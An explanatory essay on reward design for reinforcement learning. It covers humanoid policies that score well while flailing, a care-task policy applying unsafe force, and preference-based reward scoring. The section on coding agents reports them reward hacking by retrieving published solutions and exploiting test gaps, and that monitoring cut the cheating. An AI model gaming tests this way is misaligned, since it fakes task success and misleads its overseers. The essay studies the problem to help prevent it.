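Language models that revise reward code by trial and error don't seem to get closer to the intended reward either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measures the distance between each system's reward and the one supplied with the task, ignoring safe shaping. Four systems revised their rewards over five rounds on ten robot-manipulation tasks. The distance fell significantly in only 1 of the 40 combinations of system and task, and it rose in 10. The trained policies can therefore improve without the reward describing the task more accurately.

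### Humanoids that score well without walking

The same benchmark, HumanoidBench, is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, and it shows that a reward supplied by experts can also fail to capture the intended behaviour. Its walking reward multiplies scores for upright posture, forward speed and low effort. The speed score rises until the robot reaches 1 metre per second. The crawling reward is similar, but scores the robot on keeping its body low and staying inside a tunnel. Such a formula can easily pass checks on units and ranges.

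Two of the researchers watched video clips of 67 policies that had learned to walk or crawl from rewards written by a language model. Nine of the policies reached more than 75% on HumanoidBench's own reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs as they moved. To check whether training alone explained this, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the reward itself allows such behaviour.

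The robot's backwards hopping shows that the reward's description omits which way the robot faces. A designer could add a term for the direction it faces, but the robot might still flail.

How natural a movement looks is partly a matter of taste, and the two raters knew the purpose of the study. Across all the tasks they rated, they agreed less on naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than on whether the robot had completed the task (0.83). They had little doubt about the humanoid clips, though. They gave the lowest possible mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings and reported high confidence every time. For completing the task, they gave these clips an average of 0.10 out of 1, compared with an average reward score of 0.33. In most clips they saw little that counted as walking or crawling, so they were objecting to more than how the movement looked.

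The result covers two tasks and nine high-scoring policies. Across the study's four task groups, the raters considered 75 clips largely successful and judged 11 of those (15%) very unnatural, so most successes looked acceptable.

One of the unnatural successes would have been dangerous. In a simulated care task where a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch, one policy scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The reward included terms for contact force, so its designers had thought of force but had not penalised it enough. If they had declared a safe range for the force and had the language enforce it during training, the run would have stopped. This flaw is therefore caught if declared, but only by a check that runs with the simulator.

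### Intent that nobody has stated yet

Designers may not know what they want in enough detail to write it down. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) makes this argument about coding agents, language models that write and repair software. These agents usually earn a reward when their code passes a set of tests. The team describes human intent as "underspecified by nature". People often can't say everything they expect from a program until they see one that violates an expectation, and such cases are hard to list in advance.

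The team found many mismatches between instructions and tests in tasks taken from public software projects. Some instructions were only a few words long, or referred to private discussions that the agent couldn't read. Some tests checked for something that wasn't in the instructions. Others required the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake in the original program, and a type checker would accept such a test.

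Training makes such gaps matter more because the agent learns to exploit them. In one analysis, the agent retrieved the published solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% of all attempts. In response, the team filtered out unclear tasks and monitored the agent's actions as it worked. Across three versions of a standard benchmark, the share of tasks the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

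This success is hard to reconcile with the team's claim that reward hacking is inevitable and can't be patched. The team would answer that a stronger agent will find new gaps, so the verifier must keep improving too. That is plausible for coding agents, which can search the internet and edit their own tests. But a small wheeled robot can behave in far fewer ways that its designer didn't expect, so fixing the docking condition once may be enough.

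The paper also cites Rice's theorem as independent support for the view that no verifier can be perfect. But undecidability is a separate problem from rewarding the wrong behavior. The docking specification has a time limit, declared ranges and simple conditions, so the checker can decide everything it needs to about the text, yet the specification still rewards a robot for stopping short of the plug.

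### Whether people can read a short reward correctly

Supporters of restricted languages can still argue that these languages make intent easier to examine. In the original Python function, the docking condition was one `if` statement among eight terms. In the specification, it stands on its own line beside the word `success`, where a colleague is more likely to ask whether 5 centimetres is close enough. Putting true reward and shaping in separate blocks gives a reviewer less to read, and expressing weights as prices lets the reviewer compare them with real costs.

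But a short specification can also mislead. Take a rule in temporal logic for a robot that is already on its dock:

```
not leave until charged
```

Suppose a rule says that a robot must stay at its dock until it is charged, and the dock is broken. In everyday English, a robot that waits there forever obeys the rule, because it never leaves early. In the usual form of temporal logic, it violates the rule, because "until" also requires that the robot eventually be charged. A reader might also expect the robot to leave once it is charged, but the rule doesn't require that.

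A study with the same hungry-and-thirsty gridworld gives some idea of how well people read even simpler rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, showed 11 practitioners pairs of ready-made rewards and asked which one better matched an expert's preferences. Each reward depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The participants could watch 12 recorded runs and see how the expert ranked them. In 65% of cases they picked the reward that trained better agents, when guessing would give 50%. Six of the 11 did no better than chance.

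The researchers deliberately chose rewards that were hard to compare, including some that ranked states by their immediate appeal, so a reviewer would probably do better with ordinary pairs. But the participants did research on reinforcement learning, and each reward was about as short as a reward can be. Writing a specification in a small, readable form is evidently not enough to make its consequences clear.

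### Scoring a reward against ranked behaviour

The participants did much better when the researchers also gave them a score for each reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a person's ranking of recorded runs with the ranking that the reward produces. For every pair of runs that the person has ranked, a program calculates the two returns and checks whether they agree with the person. The score is

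$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X$ counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y$ the pairs that only the person ties. Complete agreement gives 1 and a fully reversed ranking gives −1.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with a driving reward that tolerates too much risk. A safe drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A driver who crashes one time in ten has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car. A person would probably rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one, which gives a score of $(5 - 1)/6$, or about 0.67.

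With this score, the participants chose the better reward 93% of the time, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. They also reported less mental effort. They were faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out the time spent ranking the runs.

However, the researchers generated the study's "expert" ranking from the true measure of success, the number of steps on which the agent was fed, rather than asking a person. The participants therefore saw a score that measured how well each reward matched the correct answer. A real expert might rank some runs inconsistently or overlook something important, and the researchers warn that the score would then be misleading.

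The score can expose the flaw in the docking bonus if the recordings continue for a few seconds after the episode ends. Here are four runs in the order a designer would rank them, with their discounted returns from the repaired specification, leaving out the shaping:

| Recording | Return |
|---|---|
| Comes within 5 cm on step 50, then plugs in | 2.2 |
| Comes within 5 cm on step 50, then stops at 4 cm | 2.2 |
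| Never moves | −8.7 |
| Hits a wall on step 10 | −11.0 |

The reward ranks five pairs as the designer does and ties the first two runs, so the score is $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5}$, or about 0.91. If the two robots approach the dock in the same way, every input is identical until the episode ends, so changing the weights cannot break the tie. If no choice of weights raises the score to 1, the specification may lack an input or end the episode too early.

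A restricted language could make such comparisons part of the specification:

```
prefer run1 over run2
prefer run2 over run3
```

The checker would compute the returns from the recordings, without any training, and reject a reward whose returns contradict the declaration. Under the standard for prevention, the docking flaw would then count as "caught if declared." To write this declaration, the designer only has to watch the second robot and notice that something is wrong, whereas a general statement that success requires charging would require the designer to identify that principle in advance.

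This check also works well when shaping is kept separate from the true reward. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping never changes the score in tasks that continue forever, as long as the runs in each comparison have the same distribution of starting states. Recordings stop partway, so it is safest to compute the returns from the true-reward block alone.

### Designing weights with the score

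Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) later asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for LunarLander, the spacecraft task. This time the preferences came from one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. The participants saw 15 of those pairs. All of them could see the return that their current weights gave to each clip, and six also saw the alignment score.

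The researchers then trained agents on the final rewards. With the score, the spacecraft landed on the pad in 63% of test runs on average, compared with 20% without it. The researchers report the difference as statistically significant, but it depends on very few people. The group without the score had five members and a standard error of 0.20, which is about as large as it can be for five success rates that average 0.20. One person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. If a second person's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

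The score also didn't save much work, since participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. The researchers then trained reward models directly from the comparisons, using a smooth version of the score. The static checks still apply if such training only adjusts the weights of declared terms, but if it produces a neural network, a reviewer can't read the reward line by line.

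This study can't show whether comparisons help designers discover missing considerations, because the researchers assumed that the eight given terms were sufficient to express the goal. The same assumption would be false in the docking task, where distance, heading, effort and the other original inputs are not enough for a robot that has to plug in.

Comparisons also cover only recorded behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the gridworld, scores based on 12 runs closely matched scores based on 1,200. A real robot has more ways to fail, and if no recording shows it stopping at 4 centimetres, the docking reward gets a perfect score. The designer may have to train an agent, watch it, and add a comparison whenever it does something unwanted. This is still trial and error, but each mistake remains in the specification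 as a test for the next version. Booth and colleagues' participants kept no such tests, and many abandoned better rewards for worse ones.

Some failures don't show up on video. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores for simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 for the care tasks. From the camera's distance, the raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the patient. A person comparing two clips of the scratching robot could easily prefer the one where it presses with 3,000 newtons, unless the display also shows the force.
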